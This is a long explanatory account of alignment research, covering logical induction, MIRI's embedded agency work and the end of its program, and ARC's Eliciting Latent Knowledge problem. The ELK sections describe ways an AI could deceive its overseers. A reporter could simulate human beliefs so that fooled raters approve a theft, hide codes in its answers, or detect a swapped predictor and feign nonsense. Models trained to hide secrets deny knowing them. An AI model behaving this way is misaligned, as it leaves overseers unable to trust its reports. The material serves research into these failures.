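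The more important theorem shows that the inductor learns to trust theorems before they are proved. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. The proofs might take 10 days, then 100, then 1,000, so that the deductive process falls further behind the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones.

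Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient program can find. If ever more distant digits of pi form such a sequence, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents and stays near there until the digit becomes known. Common sense also gives a probability of 10%, but standard probability theory requires 0 or 1 because the digit follows from the definition of pi.

Logical inductors are also well calibrated if the share of true sentences at a given price converges. Among the sentences that an inductor prices at about 80 cents, for example, about 80 percent turn out to be true. The share may not converge if sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit makes each whole block true or false. Fifty cents is the right price for each new block, but after a large block of true sentences the inductor's record looks badly calibrated. For such sequences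 the theorem guarantees only that the share of true sentences comes close to the price infinitely often.

The remaining theorems concern an inductor's beliefs about its own axioms and prices, where Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit systems that rely on proof. An inductor based on Peano Arithmetic comes to expect that no search of a given length will find a contradiction in those axioms, for any length that a program can compute. But the probability it assigns to the axioms being consistent, with no limit on search length, never reaches 1. An inductor can also handle the self-referential sentence "my price on day n is below 80 cents". The sentence's price approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

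Roughly, the self-trust theorem shows that an inductor gives a sentence a probability of at least about 95 percent, conditional on its later giving that sentence more than 95 percent. Löb's theorem does not block this kind of trust, because the inductor is never certain. This is an advance on the agents that acted only on proofs, but it covers only trust in later beliefs, and the choice of a successor also depends on what the successor will do with its beliefs.

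### What the criterion leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To set one day's prices, it tries one list of fractions after another and checks each against every way of labeling the relevant sentences true or false. Each additional sentence can double the number of labelings. They give no running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

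The guarantees have a deeper weakness, which is that they describe what happens eventually, and no one can say in general when that is. If a program could compute, for any sentence and any level below $1, a day after which the price would stay above that level if the sentence is provable, you could use it to decide whether any sentence has a proof. You would search for a proof while checking the prices after the computed days against 90 cents, 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on. The price of a sentence without a proof settles somewhere below $1, so it would eventually be below one of these levels after the computed day, which would show that no proof exists. One of the two searches would always end, but no program can decide which sentences are provable. Every logical inductor therefore has this limitation.

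A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, because the change affects any trader's winnings by only a limited amount. A market could price every sentence at 50 cents for a billion days and still satisfy the criterion. An engineer therefore cannot use these theorems to show that a particular system's beliefs are reliable today, which a safety case would need to show.

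Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties from the earlier literature, and their algorithm has 12 of them. Some of the gaps are unavoidable. For example, one might want a reasoner to approach certainty about a general law, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", as it sees more examples. No computable method can do this for all true laws and also have consistent beliefs in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues chose consistency. They designed the algorithm to have only two of the 12 properties, computability and resistance to efficient traders. The other ten followed without being designed for, which is good evidence that the criterion captures something general about reasoning.

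Two of the missing properties matter most for agents. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences in whatever order its traders bet on them, and cannot focus its effort on the one that bears on a decision. It also gives no clear account of impossible cases. An agent choosing between two actions has to consider what would happen if it took each one, but if it runs a fixed program, the program determines which action it takes, and assuming it takes the other leads to a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues call their inductors' handling of such cases interesting but unclear. Logical induction is a far more complete theory of belief than anything MIRI had before, but MIRI's agenda also needed a theory of how agents should make decisions.

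### Three years of work and one walk to the office

Scott Garrabrant, the paper's first author, earned his doctorate in combinatorics, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). His own account, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, starts in June 2013, when he was thinking about the topic alone. That December he described his first proposal to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person from a local meetup but who turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem. They tried to make the proposal work and gave it up in 2014.

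Garrabrant then set a more concrete target, the Benford test. Under Benford's law, large numbers generated by a fast-growing formula start with the digit 1 about 30 percent of the time. To pass the test, an algorithm had to converge on the right frequency in cases like this, where no quick calculation can predict the individual answers. His group failed to find one for about six months. In March 2015 he found an algorithm that passed, but he considered it ugly, and it did not clearly settle on a probability for any single sentence. Demski's older algorithm did settle on probabilities but had not passed the test. Garrabrant's next goal was to find one algorithm that did both.

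Garrabrant worked on it for about ten months, during which he joined MIRI full time. In February 2016, while walking to work, he noticed that both requirements were special cases of the condition that no gambler with limited starting wealth should be able to win without limit. His colleague Jessica Taylor pointed out that considering only continuous gamblers would make stable prices possible, and the two proved the central result that same day. They spent the next six months cleaning up the theory, though the first version already had nearly all the properties in the published paper. MIRI announced the theory on 12 September 2016, a little over three years after Garrabrant began.

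The account includes no forecast, so the work can't be judged early or late. It shows that the failed attempts contributed to the result. The insight combined two requirements that Garrabrant had arrived at by trying simpler problems. An algorithm from November 2015, which let hypotheses abstain from predicting on some days, already resembled the final one. The core proof took a day once he had the right question.

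### Who has used it

The paper drew attention outside MIRI immediately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, called it a "major 130-page paper" that addressed a question his blog's readers kept raising. Within a month, MIRI (2016) listed four follow-up posts on its research forum, including one on variations of the criterion. In the slides *Logical Induction*, Critch proposed using inductors to pose and solve new alignment problems. The slides also compare the theory with ordinary probability theory. They have three question marks where a set of basic axioms would go, and although the definition worked, no one had derived it from simpler principles.

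Later work has mostly taken up the definition. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls the result the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and draws on its market to study bets on claims that no observation will ever settle. *Math for AI safety* suggests that a program could use logical induction to update its confidence that another program will cooperate while both are still searching for proofs. This would extend the work on FairBot, but the survey is inviting mathematicians to work on the idea, and nearly all of that design space remains unexplored.

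The use closest to current AI systems is *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which proposes training language models so that an opponent with limited computing power cannot make a Dutch book against them. The opponent is a program that learns, so the method pits prices against bounded traders, as logical induction does. The paper cites logical induction as a precedent, but it also builds on statisticians' work from around 2002 that measured inconsistency by the size of a guaranteed betting loss. The idea of judging a reasoner by what an efficient opponent can win from it has therefore reached machine learning ten years after the logical induction theorem, though it did not come from MIRI alone. The theorem's 2016 guarantees do not carry over to a trained network.

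## MIRI's later theory and the closing of its program

A theory of decisions has to cover agents that act inside the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties this creates. It compares Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she wants to change. Alexei sees the game through a screen and affects it only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy has no controller, is smaller than her world, and is made of the same material as everything around her, so she can change her own mind in harmful ways.

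Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's problems into four areas. Decision theory covers how she can compare several actions when she will take only one. Embedded world-models covers reasoning about a world too large to fit in her head, where every hypothesis she can hold is at least partly false. Robust delegation includes trusting a more intelligent successor and getting it to accept correction. Subsystem alignment is about the parts of a single agent. A part whose only job is to make money might suggest plans that make money and ruin everything else, and an agent that searches through a rich enough set of solutions can create such a part by accident.

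The trouble with decisions appears even when an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose the agent searches for proofs about what it would get in each case. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
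2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent's proof system can establish this.
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but it leads this agent to take $5 instead of $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent's own choice makes the absurd proof correct. An agent that uses ordinary probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, it has to divide by zero to work out what taking the $10 would be worth.

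MIRI already had a tool for one related difficulty, agents that predict each other. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle, such as whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above 50 percent. If the probability is exactly 50 percent, the oracle may answer at random. This avoids the usual paradox, in which a program asks the oracle about itself and then does the opposite. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so either answer is allowed. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) lists reflective oracles among MIRI's advances. They show that agents can predict each other without contradiction, but they don't show how to build such agents, because nobody can build an oracle.

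MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) singled out two newer frameworks as the organization's most interesting public work of that year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as one of many ways to divide up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may all be false. After Cartesian frames, Garrabrant began to study time.

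### Finite factored sets

Statistical data can sometimes show which of two things came first. The best-known method, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, starts with a list of variables, such as a patient's symptoms and diseases, and uses their statistical relationships to infer which ones influence which. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objects that the results depend heavily on which variables are listed. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom, for example, will reason from the wrong variables. Garrabrant wanted to start with only a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and to consider every variable definable on them. Many of these variables determine one another exactly, which Pearl's method can't handle, so Garrabrant developed a different one.

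Two bits have four possible outcomes, 00, 01, 10 and 11. A variable sorts the outcomes into groups. "First bit" sorts them into {00, 01} and {10, 11}, and "do the bits match?" sorts them into {00, 11} and {01, 10}. A factorization is a set of variables, none of them constant, such that every way of choosing one value for each picks out exactly one outcome. "First bit" and "second bit" form a factorization. "First bit" and "do the bits match?" also form one. For example, a first bit of 0 and a mismatch pick out only 01. All three variables together do not form one, because no outcome has two 0s and a mismatch. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations, and the variables in the factorization are its factors.

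The number of factorizations grows quickly with the size of the set. A set of four outcomes has 4, a set of eight has 1,681, and a set of 24 has more than 4 × 10²¹, although a set with a prime number of outcomes has only one. Garrabrant was surprised to find these numbers missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and added them in April 2021.

He then defines three terms:

- The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value.
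- Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- A variable comes before another if the second one's history includes everything in the first one's. It comes strictly before if the second history also includes something more.

If the factors are "first bit" and "do the bits match?", each factor's history contains only itself. The second bit's history contains both factors, because you need both to work it out, so the first bit comes strictly before the second. If the factors are instead "first bit" and "second bit", neither bit comes before the other. The factors are like independent coin tosses that determine everything else, with later events depending on more of the tosses.

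Nobody can observe the factors directly, so Garrabrant needed a link between orthogonality and data. His main theorem is that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. A similar result holds for independence given a third variable. To prove this, he turns each event into a polynomial whose unknowns stand for the probabilities of the factors' values, so that independence becomes an equation between polynomials.

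In his simplest example, X is the first of two bits, Y is the second, and V, written "X XOR Y", records whether they differ. For instance, X could be a bit sent over a noisy telephone line and Y the bit that arrives, so that V records whether noise flipped it. Suppose 20 percent of the bits sent are 1s and noise flips 10 percent of all bits. Out of 100 transmissions, about 72 are 00, 8 are 01, 2 are 10 and 18 are 11. Noise flips 8 of the 80 zeros sent and 2 of the 20 ones, so a flip is equally likely for either. But 8 of the 26 ones that arrive are flips, compared with only 2 of the 74 zeros. V is therefore independent of X but not of Y.

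Garrabrant infers the order in time from only two facts, that X is orthogonal to V and that V is not constant. H(X) denotes the history of X.

1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(V).
2. X and V are orthogonal, so no factor in H(X) is in H(V). All of H(X) is therefore in H(Y).
3. X and Y together determine V, so by the same reasoning all of H(V) is in H(Y).
4. V is not constant, so H(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X), so X comes strictly before Y.

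This argument works for every factored set that fits the two facts, including sets with structure that the four outcomes don't reveal. A longer example recovers the order of three bits.

Inferring orthogonality from data is less secure. The theorem is about all distributions in which the factors are independent, but an observer has data from only one, and two variables can be independent in one distribution by coincidence. For example, if half of the bits sent are 1s, a flip is equally likely whichever bit arrives. An observer who concluded from this that V is orthogonal to both bits would find that no factored set fits the data. Pearl's method also has to assume that such coincidences don't occur.

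Garrabrant's main results also require a finite number of outcomes. He suggested applications to embedded agency, where the order of events becomes confusing if an agent can base its decision on a prediction of that same decision. He called these suggestions speculative and expected some to be dead ends. His theorem answers the question he posed about time, but it does not give an agent a way to choose between the two bills.

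### Outside opinions of the agenda

The Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that funded MIRI, had five of MIRI's papers reviewed in 2016 by seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisors. Some reviewers found some of the work novel and impressive, but the foundation concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work. It called this conclusion especially tentative, and some of its advisors thought that a version of MIRI's agenda could be very valuable.

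In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the foundation's work on technical AI safety, estimated about a 25 percent chance that theory of this kind would apply to advanced AI systems. After allowing for how few AI researchers supported the work, he gave a 20 percent chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if researchers did little other alignment work. He expected other approaches to make much of the theory unnecessary, so his final estimate was 10 percent.

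One of his main reasons was that he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system, though researchers had long had Solomonoff's ideal predictor and AIXI, an ideal agent based on it. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he considered this a much smaller benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. He also worried that a practical approximation of an ideal agent might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. He saw more promise in training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano.

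Dewey was unsure how much weight to give the agenda's unpopularity. He believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, even though few philosophers championed it, so the agenda's lack of admirers could reflect MIRI's distance from universities. But the computer scientists had mostly described the papers accurately, and he doubted that poor communication explained their low opinion.

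Soares replied that basic theory had helped AI before, citing Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He argued that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He compared the mistakes he feared to a decision from the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. Developers who lack the theory might make a similar choice early on that is very hard to undo. Soares did not match each of MIRI's problems to a particular disaster because he expected a better general understanding to help against many kinds of failure.

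Events have favored Dewey's doubts about whether the theory would apply. He still had some hope for the agenda, largely because advanced AI might look unlike the machine learning of 2017, but the leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks, and their designers did not start from MIRI's ideal agents. This does not settle whether such systems can be made safe without the theory, which was Soares's concern. Dewey wanted the work to continue at about the same size, because few other people were doing it and it would matter a great deal if he was wrong. The foundation was still MIRI's largest listed donor in 2020.

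### The undisclosed research

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research while continuing its work on agent foundations. Soares outlined the new research in November 2018. The researchers wanted a new basis for optimization, the process by which a system searches for whatever scores best. They wanted it to be as widely applicable as the training method behind neural networks, but easier to understand and direct. They wrote software to test their intuitions, so good engineers could contribute, whereas the earlier work had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

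Soares called the aim of both lines "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without "accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity, which confused him at age ten as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By 20 he was no longer confused, because later mathematicians had worked out clear concepts that a student can learn. Logical induction counts as a success by this standard, although Soares acknowledged that it had no practical use for machine learning researchers. Outsiders will find the standard hard to apply because a researcher can feel less confused and still be wrong. Secrecy about the results makes it even harder to apply.

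MIRI had recently decided to keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares feared that insights into how to direct a powerful AI might also help people build one. He said this fear had made researchers avoid whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time. He expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit people, get feedback and raise money, but he predicted that research would go significantly faster overall.

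Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, came to the opposite conclusion after working at MIRI. He had the impression that secrecy slowed research significantly, because secret work lacks the feedback public work gets. He also never had a clear idea of what would happen if MIRI found something good enough. Neither he nor Soares had measurements, but Demski was judging the policy from years of experience with it rather than forecasting its effects, as Soares was.

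Secrecy also made progress hard for outsiders to judge. Soares reported in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem and said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." In its fundraising appeal that year, MIRI called its recent public results on agent foundations "relatively small" compared with that paper and another forthcoming one. Donors could not check the tiling result until the paper appeared.

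Soares also wrote in 2018 that nobody on the team expected the new research to fail soon. A year later MIRI still reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In MIRI's December 2020 update, Soares announced that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

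Soares and his colleagues were dissatisfied with both the results and the speed of the work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected. Soares added that the work was moving too slowly, given how soon he thought there might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He was also not sure that the project was sound.

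Unlike the counterexamples in MIRI's corrigibility paper, this failure gave outsiders little to build on, because the technical details were private and even the researchers could not identify the cause. But the verdict applied only to the research that began in 2017. MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale, and Garrabrant published his work on factored sets the following year.

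### The end of the agent foundations team

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI's leaders looked for more promising plans but found no technical one they believed in. By early 2024 they had put policy and public communication ahead of research, and their main goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. New language models had impressed some staff more than they expected, and politicians and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI had expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

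In June 2024 MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. MIRI said this was because Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough. The announcement praised the team's "stellar work". MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as a separately funded group under MIRI's legal sponsorship, but decided that a full separation made more sense.

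MIRI's leaders seem to have closed the program because they doubted the approach itself as well as its speed, even though they admired the team's work. MIRI was campaigning for a halt to AI development, which would give slow theoretical work the time it needed. When a reader pointed this out, a member of MIRI's staff replied that the organization still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it.

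Soares and Yudkowsky also doubted that people could solve technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They thought humanity should not attempt it yet, but should first find ways to make some people smarter and then leave the problem to those people. If they were right, hiring more researchers of the same ability would not have saved the program. At least one colleague disagreed with the new priorities and argued that MIRI had the most to offer in the long run through research, including theory that drew on agent foundations.

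Some people at MIRI still defended the older work after the team left. In 2025 one employee, giving a personal opinion, called agent foundations a clear success for its time and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency across AI. The employee also said that a later, more ambitious research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Researchers outside MIRI have used FairBot and the corrigibility conditions, which supports part of the praise for agent foundations, but they have mostly used them to study idealized agents.

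The team's members planned to continue as independent researchers. A new umbrella group, the Agent Foundations Field Network, applied for funding for several of them but received relatively little, so they mostly had to apply for grants individually. By August 2024 Demski had been unemployed for a little over a month and was asking readers to support him through small subscriptions. He had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that ended with the team's departure, and then worked on grant and job applications. He intended to keep working on the tiling problem, and *Understanding Trust* followed in 2025.

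## ARC's problem of getting a model to report what it knows

MIRI's researchers studied idealized agents, whereas Christiano and his colleagues at ARC began with the way companies already train neural networks. In December 2021 they published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a long report on one weakness in that training. The report is about how to train a model to report facts that it has inferred but that people can't check for themselves. Researchers call this problem ELK.

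### The vault and the two reporters

The main example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's locks, traps and other devices while people watch through a camera. The core of the system is a neural network that takes the first part of a video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for the actions whose predicted video people would rate most highly, as in Christiano's earlier example of an AI that might take over its own cameras.

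A plan too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. More cameras would help only until the search found a plan that fooled those too. Christiano and colleagues also thought it dangerous to rely on adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

To predict correctly that the camera will show a picture of the diamond, the predictor has to take the picture into account somewhere in its calculations. In that sense it knows that the diamond is gone. ARC therefore wanted to add a reporter, a second output that draws on those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would see the answers before they rated a plan.

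The obvious way to train the reporter is on situations simple enough that people can be sure what happened. The reporter scores better when its answers match theirs, and the developer hopes it will keep answering truthfully in situations people can't follow.

Christiano and colleagues tested this hope on an imaginary case in which the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, such as the diamond's location and what the camera shows, with arrows showing which depend on which. Once you know some of the values, you can use the rules of probability to work out how likely each possible value of the others is. The predictor's net may look nothing like the human one; for example, it might have no variable for the diamond, only a separate variable for what is at each point in space.

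Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator looks up the relevant variables in the predictor's net and converts them into human terms. It searches the points in space, finds the diamond in the thief's bag and answers "No".
- The human simulator uses only the video and the actions. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and answers "Yes".

Suppose the training set has 1,000 videos and people label all of them correctly. Both reporters match all 1,000 labels, so the score does not favor either one. If people mislabel three videos, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and still matches 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 997. Training then favors the human simulator, and a system that chooses plans by the simulator's answers can again earn high ratings by fooling people.

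### Proposing a strategy and finding where it fails

ARC's method for attacking the problem is a stricter form of the routine that Xu describes for theoretical research in general. Christiano and colleagues present it as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker":

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a case, including how the predictor and the people reason in it.
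3. The builder describes the honest reporter that training should produce in this case.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that training might produce instead.
5. The builder shows that the breaker's case makes no sense, or goes back to step 1.

The breaker wins only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and has the information to answer correctly. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, so it uses clear-cut cases, such as a missing diamond. The builder's strategy must use only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone.

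Under ARC's worst-case standard, the breaker doesn't have to show that a counterexample is likely. The breaker can assume that the model reasons with a tidy Bayes net, although Christiano and colleagues expect real networks to be much messier.

One way to defeat the human simulator is to find training examples that it gets wrong. A trusted person could operate the vault, invent tricks that fool other people, and label the videos herself. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observers check only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers is then penalized in training. But the breaker can describe a reporter that imitates a more careful observer who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter gets every training video right, and still fails when the AI uses a trick based on physics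 that no person knows.

People could learn more physics, perhaps with AI assistants to speed up the science. The breaker replies that science may be an inefficient way to acquire what a network learns in training. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. People with limited resources might therefore never catch up with the predictor, and the reporter could imitate the best-informed people those resources allow.

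Better data did not seem to be enough, so ARC considered penalties that depend on how the reporter works inside. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's terms to human ones, so a penalty for complexity might favor the translator. If the human model took a million symbols to write down and the dictionary took 200,000, the penalty would work as intended. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms and the question is how many people are in the room, the dictionary has to cover every level between atoms and people. It might grow to five million symbols while the human model stays at one million, and the penalty would then select the simulator.

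Penalizing computation time is more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator has to run inference in the human model from scratch, while the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. The breaker has to assume that the training questions are fairly easy to answer within the human model. The simulator's computation time then stays fixed, but the translator may have to read a large share of the predictor's variables, of which there could be ten trillion. Harder questions help only if the translator can answer them and the simulator can't do so quickly. Both might fail on a question about an encrypted message, for instance. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone would find suitable questions, and left the problem open.

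A related proposal penalizes a reporter for waiting for the predictor's last results. The predictor can compute that a theft has happened before it computes everything the camera will show, so an honest reporter could answer early. The counterexample is a careful thief who first rigs the camera and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once he has rigged it, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter can therefore finish before an honest one by answering "still there" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. That answer will be wrong whenever the thief takes the diamond.

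Another test is to connect the reporter to a different predictor. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for general readers, compares this to playing a Japanese recording to a Chinese translator whom you suspect of making things up. An honest reporter should produce nonsense, because it learned to translate a different predictor, while a human simulator should answer as before. But a dishonest reporter could check whether it is connected to its usual predictor and deliberately produce nonsense if it isn't. The check needs few extra parameters if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation based on a few physical laws would.

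These exchanges rely on informal judgment. Christiano and colleagues rarely wrote out a strategy or counterexample in full, because they trusted that they could if a dispute arose. Some cases also combine several pessimistic assumptions, so a strategy that fails in one of them might still work on every network anyone ever trains.

In the report, ARC was optimistic about the problem. It had first thought the core difficulty was finding any training score that favored the direct translator, but several techniques now seemed to handle the simplest version of that difficulty. Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year, enough to change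 the overall picture.

### The prize contest

In January 2022 ARC invited outsiders to take the builder's side. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, lists nine pessimistic assumptions that a winning strategy had to work under. One is that the translation between the two Bayes nets may be arbitrarily complex. Another is that once someone has tampered with the vault, people may be unable to discover it, whatever they do afterward. An entrant could win without solving ELK by proposing a strategy that forced the breaker to assume something new.

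Prizes started at $5,000. ARC offered $50,000 for a strategy it had not considered, if the strategy looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. It also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so it was willing to reward ideas it already knew.

ARC received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round, which closed on 14 January. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC awarded $70,000 for them, including $20,000 to Sam Marks. By the final deadline on 15 February, ARC had received 197 proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

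ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries. But most explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and it admitted it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Fewer than 20 families of ideas covered about 90 percent of the submissions. Fifteen individuals and a team of three won with versions of a single idea, more entries than for all the other winning ideas combined.

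Their idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should help more than answers based on human beliefs. The first problem is that a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Entrants responded by allowing only short answers that are consistent with one another. The breaker then also had to assume that the video leaves open many facts that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The reporter could make up answers about these facts and use them as the code. Excluding irrelevant questions would rule out the moon example, but any scene in which tampering is possible leaves other facts open.

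Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. What happens in the room hardly changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, and neither do the direct translator's answers, but the human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well. A training score could penalize such jumps by comparing situations in which the predictor's internal states are almost the same. But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the stored text while completely changing the situation it describes. The direct translator's answers would then jump too, and the score would penalize them.

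Several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, though ARC did not say which ones. The largest prize awarded was $20,000, so it seems that no entry met the conditions for the top prize. The contest gave people outside ARC a public catalog of strategies, each with the extra assumption that defeats it. It may also have brought people into the field, since the names of two winners, Marks and Mary Phuong, appear in the author lists of later experiments on hidden knowledge.

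The contest shows that many people who start on the same problem at once will mostly repeat one another's first steps, though its setup made repetition likely. The entrants had all read the same report, many were new to the problem, and they had a few weeks at most. ARC had also told them which directions it thought promising. People who worked for a year and read about each other's failures might have tried a wider range of approaches. ARC's own researchers judged the entries and acknowledged that many decisions were fuzzy and that their standards had shifted between the two halves of the contest.

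### What experimenters did with the problem

ELK soon attracted researchers who wanted to test methods on real language models. The research group EleutherAI, for example, started a project described in its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Many of these experiments involve reading a model's activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Researchers use the total to guess some fact, such as whether a statement is true.

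Experimenters usually train a probe on statements they know to be true or false. In 2022 Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which doesn't need statements labeled as true or false. It looks for a direction in the activations that separates contradictory statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". But properties other than truth may also separate them. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a model may represent some other property more prominently than truth, and that people may not be able to detect this. One such property could be whether most people believe the statement. Christiano and colleagues had raised a similar doubt in 2021, when they considered penalizing reporters for inconsistent answers. They suspected that a dishonest reporter could always pass such checks, because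 otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth.

Methods that use no labels can still work well on ordinary tasks. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), one such method matched training on correct labels across three benchmarks. On the benchmark about helpful and harmless answers, it clearly beat training on labels from human crowd workers. People have an answer key for these tasks, so the results don't show how the method would perform on tasks without one.

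In 2023 Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" models to create a gap between a model's output and the answer it has computed internally. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes these as language models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Mallen's team found that linear probes on the middle layers could often recover the right answer even when the model's output was wrong.

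Later experiments used models made to conceal specific information. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) used models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. When the secret word was "smile", the activations in roughly layers 30 to 37 strongly indicated that word.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) extended this to three kinds of secret: a word, an encoded instruction and the user's gender. In each case the model used the secret in its answers but denied knowing it. A smaller model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret using various tools. The best methods used only the model's text inputs and outputs, and they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the instruction and the gender, but less often for the word. Methods that read the activations helped less, partly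 because a model can refuse a direct question without computing its secret, and a reporter can't read information that the network hasn't computed.

The auditor had an easier job than ARC's reporter would have, because the kind of secret was known in advance, there were only two options for the gender, and the auditor was allowed five guesses at the instruction. Cywiński and colleagues found that their earlier training data had made the activation-based methods look unrealistically good. They had trained two of the models on little besides the secret, which left obvious traces, so they then mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

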